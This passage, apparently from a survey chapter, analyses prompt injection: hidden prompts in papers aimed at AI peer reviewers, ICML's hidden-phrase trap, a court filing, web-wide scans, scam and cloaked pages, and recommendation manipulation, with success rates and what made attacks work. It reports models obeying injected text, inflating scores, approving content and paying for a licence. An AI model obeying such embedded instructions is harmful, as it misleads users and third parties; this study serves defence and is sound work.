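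Some of the authors told Nikkei that the hidden text was a countermeasure against "lazy" reviewers, according to heise online's *Give only positive reviews*. The argument has some force, because many journals and conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, and a reviewer who obeys the ban and reads the paper will never see the instruction. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Publish to Perish* that the text can cause an unfair acceptance only if a reviewer relies on the model's output.

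Lin objects that a real trap would not ask for anything that benefits the author. It could, for instance, tell the model to review a different paper. A request for praise is also a poor way to catch reviewers who use a model, since a favourable review looks the same whether a model obeyed the instruction or a person liked the paper. When the request works, the reviewer saves time and the author gets a good score, but other authors are harmed if the conference has a limited number of places.

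One author who had hidden such a prompt said in an interview on Philosophy News that they would have used one that did not serve their own interests if they had thought of it at the time. They also worried that a reviewer who noticed an obvious trap could easily avoid it.

Another author called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. Gibney (2025) reported in *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review* that some of the papers would be withdrawn from preprint servers. Lin classes the hidden prompts as a "questionable research practice", a less serious category than misconduct, partly because that label does not require proof of each author's intent.

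### Attempted collusion

ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, took a stricter approach for its 2026 meeting. It applied the existing ban on collusion in its Code of Ethics rather than adding a new offence. ICLR reasoned that an author whose hidden instruction produces a positive review has explicitly requested and received that review, so both the author and the reviewer are accountable. If the instruction has no effect, the author has still attempted collusion, which also violates the code and can lead to rejection. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as classing hidden instructions as research misconduct, although ICLR's rule doesn't use that term.

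"Collusion" is a slightly odd term for hiding instructions in a paper, because the reviewer usually doesn't know that the author has asked for anything. ICLR addresses this by holding reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, whoever or whatever wrote it, so a reviewer whom the author deceived can also be punished. This seems fair if the reviewer submitted a model's judgement without checking it.

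The rule also differs from Microsoft's severity ratings, which depend on what an injection achieves. ICLR has to decide whether an author behaved dishonestly, and that doesn't depend on whether the reviewer's model followed the hidden instructions.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) can punish a wider group of authors. Its *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any text inserted to manipulate language models, and an author can lose all their submissions to the conference over one instance, even if some co-authors did not know about it. This gives co-authors a reason to check the final file, but a student could also lose several unrelated papers because of one collaborator's trick.

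Journals have no common rule on whether reviewers may use AI. In a survey of 100 leading medical journals that Lin cites, 46% explicitly banned it, 32% allowed it within limits and 22% gave no guidance. Starting with its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gives every paper an AI review in addition to the human ones. An instruction hidden in a paper would therefore reach a model even if no human reviewer used one. However, AAAI's AI reviews contain no scores, which removes the most obvious target for such instructions.

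### Four experiments

The discovery did not show whether the hidden text worked. Four groups of researchers have since tested similar text, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. Each model reviewed the papers with no added text, with a short text that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and with one that did the opposite. Keuper counted a rating of 6 ("borderline accept") or higher as acceptance. With the favourable text, four models accepted every paper, but some of those four had accepted nearly every paper without it. Keuper writes that many models accepted over 95% of papers with no added text, though the detailed results show only two of the ten above that level and two more at 94%. Human reviewers gave ratings of 6 or higher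 43% of the time.

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had one model, GPT-5-mini, review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, another large AI conference. When they added a general instruction to be positive, like those found on arXiv, the average rating rose from 6.86 to 7.21, but the strengths and weaknesses listed in the reviews hardly changed.

Collu and colleagues tested instructions copied from the arXiv papers. They added one to two papers that ICLR had rejected and asked GPT-4o to review each paper five times. One paper's average score went from 8.3 to 8.7 and the other's stayed at 8. The reviews still listed weaknesses despite the instruction. In a larger test on the same two papers, five instructions from arXiv had no measurable effect. The prompts that Collu and colleagues wrote themselves did work, in tests that included 26 rejected papers.

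In May 2026, Li and colleagues published the broadest comparison, a benchmark covering 12 models and 898 papers from three conferences. They hid one instruction at the start of each paper and counted how often it raised a rating that had been below 8.

| Study | Model | Measure | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keuper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Papers rated 6 or higher | 94% | 100% |
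| Keuper | GPT-5-mini | Papers rated 6 or higher | 54% | 100% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Average rating | 6.86 | 7.21 |
| Collu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Average ratings of two papers | 8.3 and 8.0 | 8.7 and 8.0 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | ICLR 2025 papers rated 8 or higher | 8.7% | 15.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | ICLR 2025 papers rated 8 or higher | 86.7% | 95.0% |
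| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | ICLR 2025 papers rated 8 or higher | 4.0% | 4.4% |

The last three rows follow from the benchmark's percentages, assuming the instruction did not lower any paper's rating from 8 or higher to below 8.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. If a model already gives a paper 8 out of 10, an instruction to be positive can't raise the score much. This affects the test by Collu and colleagues most, since GPT-4o rated both rejected papers highly from the start. It also hides the strength of the effect in Keuper's test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, where acceptance started at 94% and could rise by only six percentage points. The unfavourable text is more informative there because acceptance could fall much further, and it fell to zero.

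The choice of measure also affects how large the effect looks. GPT-5-mini appears in three of the studies, so the model alone can't explain why the effect looks enormous in one and modest in the other two. Keuper counted papers whose ratings crossed a line between 5 and 6, and 46% of papers had to cross it to raise acceptance from 54% to 100%. If each of those papers had moved by a single point, acceptance would have nearly doubled while the average rating rose by only 0.46, not much more than the 0.35 that Zhu and colleagues found. That is the smallest shift that could produce Keuper's figure. The true shift was probably larger, since the unfavourable text also took GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate to zero.

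ICLR's rating scale also distorts the benchmark because it has no 7, so a model that raises a paper one step from 6 has to give it an 8. Every rating that GPT-4o-mini raised on ICLR 2025 papers reached 8 or higher.

The reviewer's own request can have a larger effect than the hidden text. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini an example paper for every possible rating and told it to award a rating only to papers at least as good as that rating's example. It gave an 8 to half the ICLR papers, compared with 66% without the examples and 7% when told to act as a very harsh reviewer. Lin likewise found that hidden prompts did not change the output when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Keuper's models had the information that ICLR accepts under a quarter of papers, but had no example papers for comparison.

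The wording of the injections also differed. Keuper's text read like an opinion of the paper and came at the start of the user's message, where a model could treat it as the reviewer's own view. The other tests mostly used variants of a command that newspapers had already quoted, and developers may have trained their models to resist it. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, Li and colleagues found that wording mattered more than position or repetition. Zhu and colleagues also tried narrower instructions. Their general instruction never produced a 10 out of 10, but an instruction to give a specific rating did so in 30% of cases with GPT-5-mini and nearly 57% with the older GPT-4o-mini.

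Collu and colleagues tested the prompts found on arXiv with one model on two papers, which is too little to support their conclusion that the prompts did not meaningfully affect peer review. Li and colleagues used a very similar instruction, and it worked on most of the low-rated papers they gave to Google's models.

Some models appear to resist hidden instructions because they follow all instructions poorly. In Keuper's test, versions of DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 barely reacted to either text. In 56–70% of their reviews, they also ignored the reviewer's instructions by giving ratings that do not exist on ICLR's scale, such as 4.

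### How many papers the injection lifts

The benchmark reports its rates among papers that the model had rated below 8, which can make the risk to a conference look larger than it is. To get the share of all papers that the injection lifts, one has to multiply by the size of that group:

$$\text{share lifted} = P(\text{below 8}) \times P(\text{lifted to 8 or more} \mid \text{below 8})$$

Gemini 3 Flash scored 13.3% of ICLR 2025 papers below 8, and the injection lifted 62.6% of those, or about 8% of all papers (0.133 × 0.626 ≈ 0.083). GPT-5.4 scored 96.0% below 8, and the injection lifted 0.4% of those, which is also about 0.4% of all papers.

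The 8% figure is more useful to a conference where every author cheats and every reviewer uses Gemini 3 Flash, and the 62.6% figure is more useful to an author with a weak paper. An organiser considering the model should probably worry more about the 87% of papers that scored 8 or better without an injection. A quarter of the ICLR 2025 papers in the sample had been rejected by the conference. Real conferences reject a larger share, so the model would probably rate more of their submissions below 8, and the injection could lift more than 8% of the total.

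GPT-5.4 was the harsher reviewer and also resisted the instruction far better. Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, with 3.8% of its low-rated papers lifted to 8 or more. Its reviews contained fewer negative remarks after the injection in 39.6% of cases, but this is hard to interpret because any change to the text may lead a model to write a slightly different review, and the benchmark doesn't include a harmless insertion for comparison.

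Most of the 12 models in the benchmark are small or cheap versions, and the newest date from March to May 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since, so these rates may not apply to the models a reviewer would use today.

### Whether the text reaches the model

All these rates apply only if the model receives the hidden text. Keuper checked this separately and found that it depends on how the software reads a PDF. Tools that extract the stored text pass the instruction on to the model, while tools that work from an image of the page pass on only what a person could see. In 2025, ChatGPT's website extracted the text and Gemini's apparently used an image. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every paper in Keuper's main test, which supplied extracted text, but the hidden instructions may not have affected a reviewer who used Gemini's website at the time.

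It is also unclear how often reviewers upload whole papers. Lin cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified 6.5–16.9% of review sentences at AI conferences after ChatGPT's release, but reviewers can use AI to polish their sentences without uploading the paper. Suppose 10% of reviewers upload the paper, half of their tools pass on the hidden text, and the model behaves like Gemini 3 Flash. If a paper would otherwise score below 8, the chance that the hidden text raises any one review's score is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.626, or about 3%. A paper with four reviewers would have about a 12% chance of at least one inflated review. If that review went from 5 to 8, the paper's average would rise by 0.75.

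Lin recommends that journals compare the text stored in a submitted file with the text visible on the page. This would find hidden instructions regardless of their content, and a journal could do it once for each submission, before sending the file to reviewers.

### ICML's hidden phrases

The organisers of ICML 2026 used the same technique on reviewers. ICML had offered reviewers two policies on language models. Policy A banned the models from every stage of reviewing, except for incidental use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or write the review. ICML assigned Policy A only to people who had chosen it or said that either would do. It warned in advance that anyone who broke their assigned policy could lose their own submissions.

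The organisers then added a hidden instruction to the PDF of every submission, telling any model that read the file to include two phrases in its review. According to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. The phrases did not help or harm the paper and served only to mark reviews in which a model had taken part.

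ICML found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. It deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. ICML requires most papers to supply an author as a "reciprocal" reviewer of other papers (Library Learning Space, 2026), and it rejected a paper if that author had broken the no-AI rule. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of 398 reciprocal reviewers. The other 108 had no submission that depended on their reviewing.

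In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, far above the rates that Ye and colleagues measured for ordinary injections in web pages. The organisers' instruction probably worked more often because it fitted the task. A model that adds two phrases to a review is still writing the review its user asked for, and the request looks harmless.

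If reviews written with AI had escaped detection only when the model didn't follow the hidden instruction, 795 detections at 80% compliance would imply about 1,000 such reviews. The true number is probably higher. Agarwal and colleagues admit that the method was easy to get around and was publicly known for almost the whole review period. They think it may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who pasted a model's answer straight into the form. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, including those under Policy B, so the rate among reviewers who had promised not to use AI must have been higher than 1%.

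### The chance of a false accusation

ICML's organisers chose the two phrases at random, so they could calculate how often an innocent reviewer would use both by accident, without any theory of how people write. They did not use general detectors of AI-written text, which guess from style and can mistake a person's writing for a model's.

A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs. Suppose that a reviewer's own writing happens to include ten phrases from the list, which form 45 pairs. The chance that the organisers picked one of those pairs for that paper is

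$$\frac{45}{1.44 \times 10^{10}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about three in a billion. ICML received roughly 80,000 reviews in total, and even if all of them had been like this one, the chance of a single false match would be about 0.00025. Agarwal and colleagues put the actual probability at 0.0001 for all the Policy A reviews together. This is the chance that even one of the reviews was wrongly flagged by coincidence, not a chance that applies to each reviewer separately.

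The number covers only matches that happen by coincidence. A reviewer might also have found the hidden text and quoted it to complain about it, so a person read every flagged review to rule this out. A match also can't show how much of the review the model wrote. Agarwal and colleagues say only that the reviewer used a model at some point, and they don't judge the quality of the review or the reviewer's intentions.

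### Objections to the trap

NeurIPS, which meets in December 2026, also used hidden prompts, and most of the published complaints are about that conference. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the computer scientist Sören Auer objects that setting such a trap presumes bad faith and that a healthy reviewing culture can't treat "reviewers as suspects". Sara Atito, an AI researcher, thinks it puts too much blame on reviewers for the wider problems of peer review.

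A more concrete objection is that the organisers' instruction, though harmless to the model's output, nearly harmed authors who had done nothing wrong. Auer found the hidden text while converting a paper to another format, assumed that its authors had written it, and initially rejected the paper. He reversed his decision only after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it online. NeurIPS has told reviewers who ask about the prompts not to penalise the papers, but this doesn't help an author whose reviewer never asks.

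The same confusion would affect software, since a general injection detector could flag every paper that ICML sent out. Organisers who want to set traps and also screen for authors' injections would need to screen the papers before adding the traps.

The evidence may also be weaker at NeurIPS than at ICML. The Transmitter quotes telltale phrases such as "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer might easily write. NeurIPS declined to discuss its method in detail and may have used further safeguards. But ICML's estimate of false accusations depends on random phrases chosen separately for each paper, so it doesn't apply to a scheme that uses a few ordinary ones.

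Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" because they were tired of AI reviews pasted in without effort. ICML's case is strong against the reviewers, because they had agreed to the ban and knew the penalty. It is weaker against their co-authors, who lost papers over reviews they may never have seen. Some innocent authors also lost reviews of their papers, and ICML had to look for replacements.

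ICML's scheme worked by command injection, and ICML's own ban on prompt injection would cover it too if read literally. It differed from the arXiv papers because the organisers had a right to check whether reviewers were keeping a promise, and because the instruction could not improve anyone's score. It resembles the kind of trap that Lin said the authors should have set if they had really wanted to catch lazy reviewers.

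### Hidden text in court

In July 2026 a plaintiff without a lawyer tried the same thing on a court in Connecticut. The plaintiff, who was suing a medical company, hid instructions in a motion telling any AI model that read it to agree with the filing. Someone at the court noticed an unusual amount of white space on the page, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the instructions had no model to influence.

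The plaintiff called the hidden text an "audit" to find out whether the court was using AI to read filings. This defence has the same weakness as the one the arXiv authors offered, because a ruling in the plaintiff's favour would not have shown whether a model had obeyed the instruction or a judge had found the motion convincing. The plaintiff also kept hiding text after the court objected, this time jokes and a link to a video.

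Judge Walter Spader Jr. sanctioned the plaintiff on 6 August, as Berman (2026) describes in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*. He imposed no fine and let the case continue, but the plaintiff now has to file everything on paper at the clerk's office. Like ICLR, Spader held that an attempt is improper even if it has no effect. He objected mainly to the secrecy, because each side in a lawsuit must be able to see and answer what the other tells the court. He welcomed litigants' honest use of AI, and had himself used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian decision for the ruling, as quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*.

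In that earlier case, a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for a hidden instruction telling the court's AI systems not to challenge their petition, according to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026).

404 Media also gave the Connecticut motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. It mentioned the hidden instructions only when asked about them, and then said it had noticed and ignored them. 404 Media reported no test without the hidden text, so the motion may have been weak enough to lose either way.

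## Instructions to AI on public web pages: how common and how effective

An instruction hidden on a public web page can reach anyone whose assistant opens the page, while one in a conference paper or a court filing reaches only a few readers. Mark Riedl's note to Bing showed early on that this could work, but it was a single example. In 2026 researchers published measurements of how many pages contain such instructions and how often models follow them.

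### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues searched stored copies of web pages for explicit instructions to AI in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026, first posted in May and revised in November). Most of their data came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of public web pages, which provided 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They also used Censys and Shodan, two services that index what servers across the internet send out.

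A search for phrases that known injections use, such as those telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, produced 31,206 candidates. Checking confirmed 15,387 of them as instructions to AI, on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts.

Few of the people responsible seem to have written their own text. Khodayari and colleagues grouped instructions that differed only in a few words into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of all instances. One template, which tells the model to return a fixed text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. A thousand website owners seem unlikely to have chosen the same wording independently, so shared software or a single operator may be behind many of these hosts. A single host also has 540 pages that all claim to be the authoritative source on their topic. The number of people who decided to add instructions is therefore probably much smaller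 than the number of pages or hosts.

### Who places the instructions, and why

Site owners placed 78% of the instructions on their own pages. Another 20% were in material that other people posted on a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and 1.4% came from users interacting with a site. The typical author therefore owns the page, unlike in the attack on deep-research agents through Reddit comments. These instructions are still injections, because owning a page does not give someone authority over a visitor's assistant.

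Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by purpose. One instruction can have several purposes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Purpose | Instances | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Identifying bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
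| Replacing the model's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Improving the reputation of a product, page or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Disruptive instructions often appear on the same hosts as instructions meant to protect content. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 had disruptive instructions and 1,795 had protective ones, so at least 1,617 had both. Many owners apparently want to keep AI companies from collecting their pages and try to spoil the data for any crawler that does. One blog contains an instruction to write the word "cabbage" five million times. The intended target is a company's crawler, but a person who asks an assistant to summarise the blog may get the repeated word instead of a summary.

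Bot detection mostly works like ICML's trap for reviewers, but is meant to expose automated job applications, forum posts and account registrations.

The instructions about reputation matter most to other users, because they are meant to produce an answer that a reader will believe. Most promote a product or content, and others demand positive reviews or ask the model to cite the page. The 542 instances that ask for citation come from only two hosts. Only 48 instances promote a job candidate.

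### About eight pages in a million

Common Crawl alone supplied 9,676 of the affected pages, which gives a rate of

$$\frac{9{,}676}{1.2 \times 10^{9}} \approx 8 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about eight pages per million. If an assistant read ten randomly chosen pages for every question, it would come across an affected page in about one question out of 12,500.

Pages with instructions to AI were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common on sites ranked below 100,000, so an assistant that relies on well-known sources should encounter fewer of them. Even among popular sites, job listings and shopping sites had elevated rates, so someone asking what to buy may be more exposed than someone asking about history.

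The keyword search of Common Crawl produced 27,860 matches, but most were harmless. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 of them, or 43%. Many of the matches in a scan by Google were also research papers, blog posts and security articles about injection. The security firm Palo Alto Networks opens its report on web injections by asking AI agents to treat the examples as educational. Because affected pages are so rare, even a fairly accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms.

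The confirmed total is a lower bound because checking the matches removes false ones but can't add pages the search missed. The search could miss instructions in languages other than English, in images, in disguised text or in previously unseen wording. Common Crawl also contains few pages that require a login, and it could miss instructions that a site shows only to AI agents.

The choice of search phrases also affects what kind of instruction the study could find. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found try to replace the model's task outright, and they recommend that defenders look for this pattern first. But a search for phrases about disregarding instructions will mostly find instructions of this kind. It would miss a polite request to recommend a certain hotel, which would contain none of those phrases.

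Instructions tend to stay online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up the affected pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies they could retrieve from a year earlier already contained an injection. One page can therefore affect answers for a year or more. The figure can't show how fast the practice is growing, because pages whose owners had removed an instruction before October 2025 were not in the sample.

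### How often models followed the instructions

To measure compliance, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different instructions at random, each with one page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received every page in four forms:

- **Plain text**, with the page's code removed.
- **HTML**, the page's source code.
- **The raw response**, which also includes technical information that the server sends with the page.
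- **A snapshot**, a structured description of the page as a browser displays it.

The researchers ran 5,200 trials (100 × 4 × 13) and read every answer. The models followed the instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% with plain text, 1.1% with both HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% with raw responses. These rates are similar to the 0–2% that Ye and colleagues found for ordinary web injections on most models.

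Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to clues in the page's structure. About 87% of the instructions they found online were invisible to human visitors. A model that reads the source code can often tell that a sentence was hidden, but in plain text it looks like any other.

They warn that the low rates for HTML and raw responses don't prove resistance, since these inputs were sometimes too long for a model to process. Models failed to give a usable answer in 20% of HTML trials and 26% of raw-response trials. But these failures can explain only a small part of the gap. Excluding them raises the HTML rate from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still far below the 3.9% for plain text. Snapshots seldom caused failures and had the same low rate as HTML.

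Another possible explanation is that some inputs didn't contain the instruction. Converting a page to plain text normally removes comments and the server's technical information, where many injections are placed, and a snapshot may omit text that the browser doesn't display. If so, the 3.9% understates how often models obey an instruction they have received, and part of the advantage of snapshots comes from omitting the instruction.

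The results also differed by type of model. The table combines all four page formats.

| Models | Trials | Followed the instruction | No usable answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3) | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium (5) | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large, with public weights (3) | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed (2) | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

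The three small models followed 8% of instructions in plain text, the highest rate. The other groups followed 2.4–3.4% in that format. The closed models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, so the test covers only a small part of what people use, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

In six trials, the model pointed out the injected instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

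If an assistant answered 100 million questions a day and read ten random pages for each, roughly 8,000 questions would bring up an affected page. At the plain-text rate of 3.9%, about 310 answers would change. Many of those would be visibly broken, since more than half the instructions online ask for nonsense or some other disruption. The researchers counted a trial as successful if the model followed the instruction instead of summarising, so they may have missed summaries that only slightly favoured a product.

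### Google's scan and the rise in malicious cases

Google's scan, published in April 2026, also began by searching for common phrases in Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain 2–3 billion pages. Google's Gemini model then judged the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

Google found a similar mix of pranks, attempts to keep AI away, and self-promotion. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes a prank that makes assistants tweet like a baby bird, and sites that tell AI to call their company the best. Google also has a category for helpful guidance, in which site owners ask AI to include relevant context in summaries. It considers these requests benign but notes that the same method could add misinformation.

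Google found that malicious instructions, which it defined as instructions to steal data or destroy files, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no absolute counts, so the importance of this rise is hard to judge. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 instances of instructions to steal data and 157 of destructive commands. If Google started from a similar total of 170, the rise would be about 54 instances. A single website could account for that many, since some hosts repeat one instruction on hundreds of pages.

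The malicious instructions were also crude. Google mostly found individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking, and almost nobody using the advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because AI agents can now do more, which makes them better targets.

The two scans searched the same archive for similar phrases, so both would miss the same things, and their similar results confirm each other less strongly than they seem to. The largest gap is social media, which Common Crawl mostly skips because of login walls and rules against crawling. Google has reserved social media for a separate study. The mix of injections there could well be different, since users rather than the site's owner write most of the text, and bots like Grok read it all day.

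### A scam page aimed at AI advertisement review

Some attackers have been more serious. In December 2025, Palo Alto Networks reported a scam page advertising "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The attacker had also hidden text on the page for AI systems that check advertisements, claiming that the advertisement had already passed a compliance review and instructing the systems to approve it. The attacker made 24 separate injection attempts on the page, using different methods in case some failed.

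Palo Alto Networks believes the scammer's page was the first reported case of a real injection aimed at AI advertisement review. The company knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a checker in use. The page therefore shows what the scammer wanted and that they expected an AI system to read it, but it does not show that anyone saw the advertisement because of the injection.

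If this kind of attack did work, it would harm people who never see the model's answer, as with the hate-speech filter that Selvi described. They would see only an advertisement that appeared to have passed review. The attack seems relatively easy to counter, because an honest advertiser has little reason to hide text from customers. A checker could compare the page's stored text with what a visitor sees, as Lin suggested for papers, and send any page with hidden claims of approval to a human reviewer.

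Palo Alto Networks classed 9.5% of the injections in its data as attempts to get past AI moderation. It also found a page that impersonated a betting site and told AI systems to recommend it as the only official one, and a spa in Costa Rica that asked for reviews with no criticism. The firm's percentages aren't comparable with those from Common Crawl, because its data come from the traffic and sites it monitors.

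*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises two more campaigns, which the security firm Zscaler described in July 2026. In both, the attackers first manipulated search engines to rank their sites highly. This makes the low average rate on the web less reassuring, because one page near the top of the results can reach far more assistants than thousands of obscure pages.

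One campaign used a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site instructed AI agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank and rank it first. Zscaler tested 26 models, and two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real DeBank. No model did so when Zscaler supplied the genuine site. Mascellino mentions no test without the hidden text, so the imitation itself, rather than the instruction, may have caused the two errors.

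The other site was disguised as software documentation and contained an instruction for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key. Four of the 26 models made the payment.

### Text written only for AI

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested one of the blind spots of both scans. In October 2026 they requested the same pages as an ordinary browser and as various AI agents, at almost the same moment, and compared the results. Many pages change between visits, so they also repeated the browser requests to measure normal variation. The main comparison covered 4,705 popular sites.

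Only four sites addressed AI systems in text that browsers did not receive. Two sent documentation written for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, inserted a bank's sponsored text into pages for AI agents but not into those for people or Google's search crawler. Judging by the press report that Chen and colleagues cite, the publisher is Time. The page's code marked the sponsored text as advertising, but a person who reads only the assistant's answer would see that label only if the assistant included it.

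Of 77 sites whose pages contained typical wording addressed to AI, 76 sent the same text to browsers. This suggests that few popular sites show such text only to AI systems, so the scans probably miss little for that reason. However, Chen and colleagues could not imitate requests from an AI company's own network addresses, so an attacker who showed the text only to those addresses could have escaped notice.

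They found many more instructions that were published openly. Some sites have a file called llms.txt, which describes the site for language models. On about 70 of the 6,648 domains they could reach, or about 1%, this file told models how to describe the site, to prefer its pages over other sources, or to recommend its products. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on no more than 0.008% of hosts. The samples are very different, since the 6,648 domains are popular sites and Khodayari and colleagues searched the whole archive, but the contrast shows how much a search for crude commands can miss.

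Chen and colleagues then tested 66 of these directives with 118 questions and six models whose weights are public. When the directive was in the file, 56.9% of answers agreed with it, compared with 50.0% when it was absent. The second figure is presumably that high because the site's homepage already made similar claims. A system prompt that marked the retrieved text as untrusted barely reduced the difference of about seven percentage points. The researchers gave the file directly to the models, so the effect on real assistants depends on how often they read such files.

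Some of this may not be injection. A company can reasonably explain how to describe its own product, and llms.txt exists for that purpose. But telling a model to prefer the company's pages to independent sources goes further, as do "Summarize with AI" prompts that include a request to trust a company.

### Commands and false claims in recommendations

A page can influence an AI recommendation by praising a product or lying about it, without giving the AI any instructions. Many studies of AI search combine the two methods. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of attempts to gain prominence in AI answers, describes an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues in which manipulation raised the recommendation rate of an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The systems recommended the camera about a third of the time even before the manipulation, presumably because they treated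 its product page as accurate.

The survey also mentions a test in which injected text moved a product up about three places in answers from Perplexity, an AI search company. The researchers gave the system the page's address, so it did not have to find the page. The survey notes that the commercial products have changed since these experiments.

In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) tested the two methods separately. Models received 40 documents about wireless earbuds and ranked the products. Four documents covered the target brand, and Paeng added to one of them either a hidden command or persuasive text, such as exaggerated praise and a false claim to be number one. The table shows how often the target ranked in the top two.

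| Model | Unchanged documents | With a command | With persuasive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17% | 40% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 66% |

The command helped the product on GPT-4o mini, and results on three newer GPT models changed in the same direction, but it hurt the product badly on Claude Sonnet and Opus. Persuasive text helped on every model, although the increases for GPT-4o mini and Opus are small enough to be due to chance.

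The backlash also affected the brand's other pages. When Paeng replaced the target's altered document with a review of another brand, Opus still recommended the target 28% of the time. When the document stayed in, with both a command and persuasive text, Opus recommended the target in none of 50 trials. The model still answered but ranked other products higher.

Paeng suggests that an attacker could plant an obvious injection in a document about a competitor so that the model detects the command and penalizes the competitor's brand. This would harm an honest company as well as the person looking for earbuds. It would be safer for a model to ignore the command and judge the remaining evidence as usual.

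Paeng attributes the difference between the GPT and Claude models to safety training. This is plausible, but the companies' models differ in many other ways, and Haiku, also a Claude model, showed no significant drop. Sonnet and Opus had only 50 trials per condition.

In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) compared how claims and commands added to a web page affect recommendations of restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours. They saved the pages that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 found on the web, changed one page, and gave the whole set back to the model. Another model rewrote the added text up to 20 times, stopping when the chosen business came first.

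Visible claims, such as an invented ranking, put the business in first place in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 for visible commands. With the original pages, the business never came first in 160 attempts, so chance can't explain the successes. When the researchers repeated every successful manipulation, including those that used hidden or encoded text, in new conversations, the business kept first place 94% of the time on Haiku and 58% on Sonnet.

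Twelve trials are few, and an ordinary marketer might not make 20 attempts with a model's help. But the result agrees with Paeng's for the Claude models. The likely reason is that developers can train a model to ignore commands in web pages, because such commands are seldom legitimate, but can't train it to ignore claims, because it needs them to answer questions about hotels, for example. The planted recommendations in deep-research reports worked in the same way.

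These figures cover only pages that the model has already received. A plain command can also keep a page from being found, as in the product search that Yin and colleagues built, whereas false praise can repeat the words that customers search for. False praise may therefore work better than an injected command for misleading shoppers through an AI assistant.

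## False e-mail summaries and Google's layered defence of Gemini

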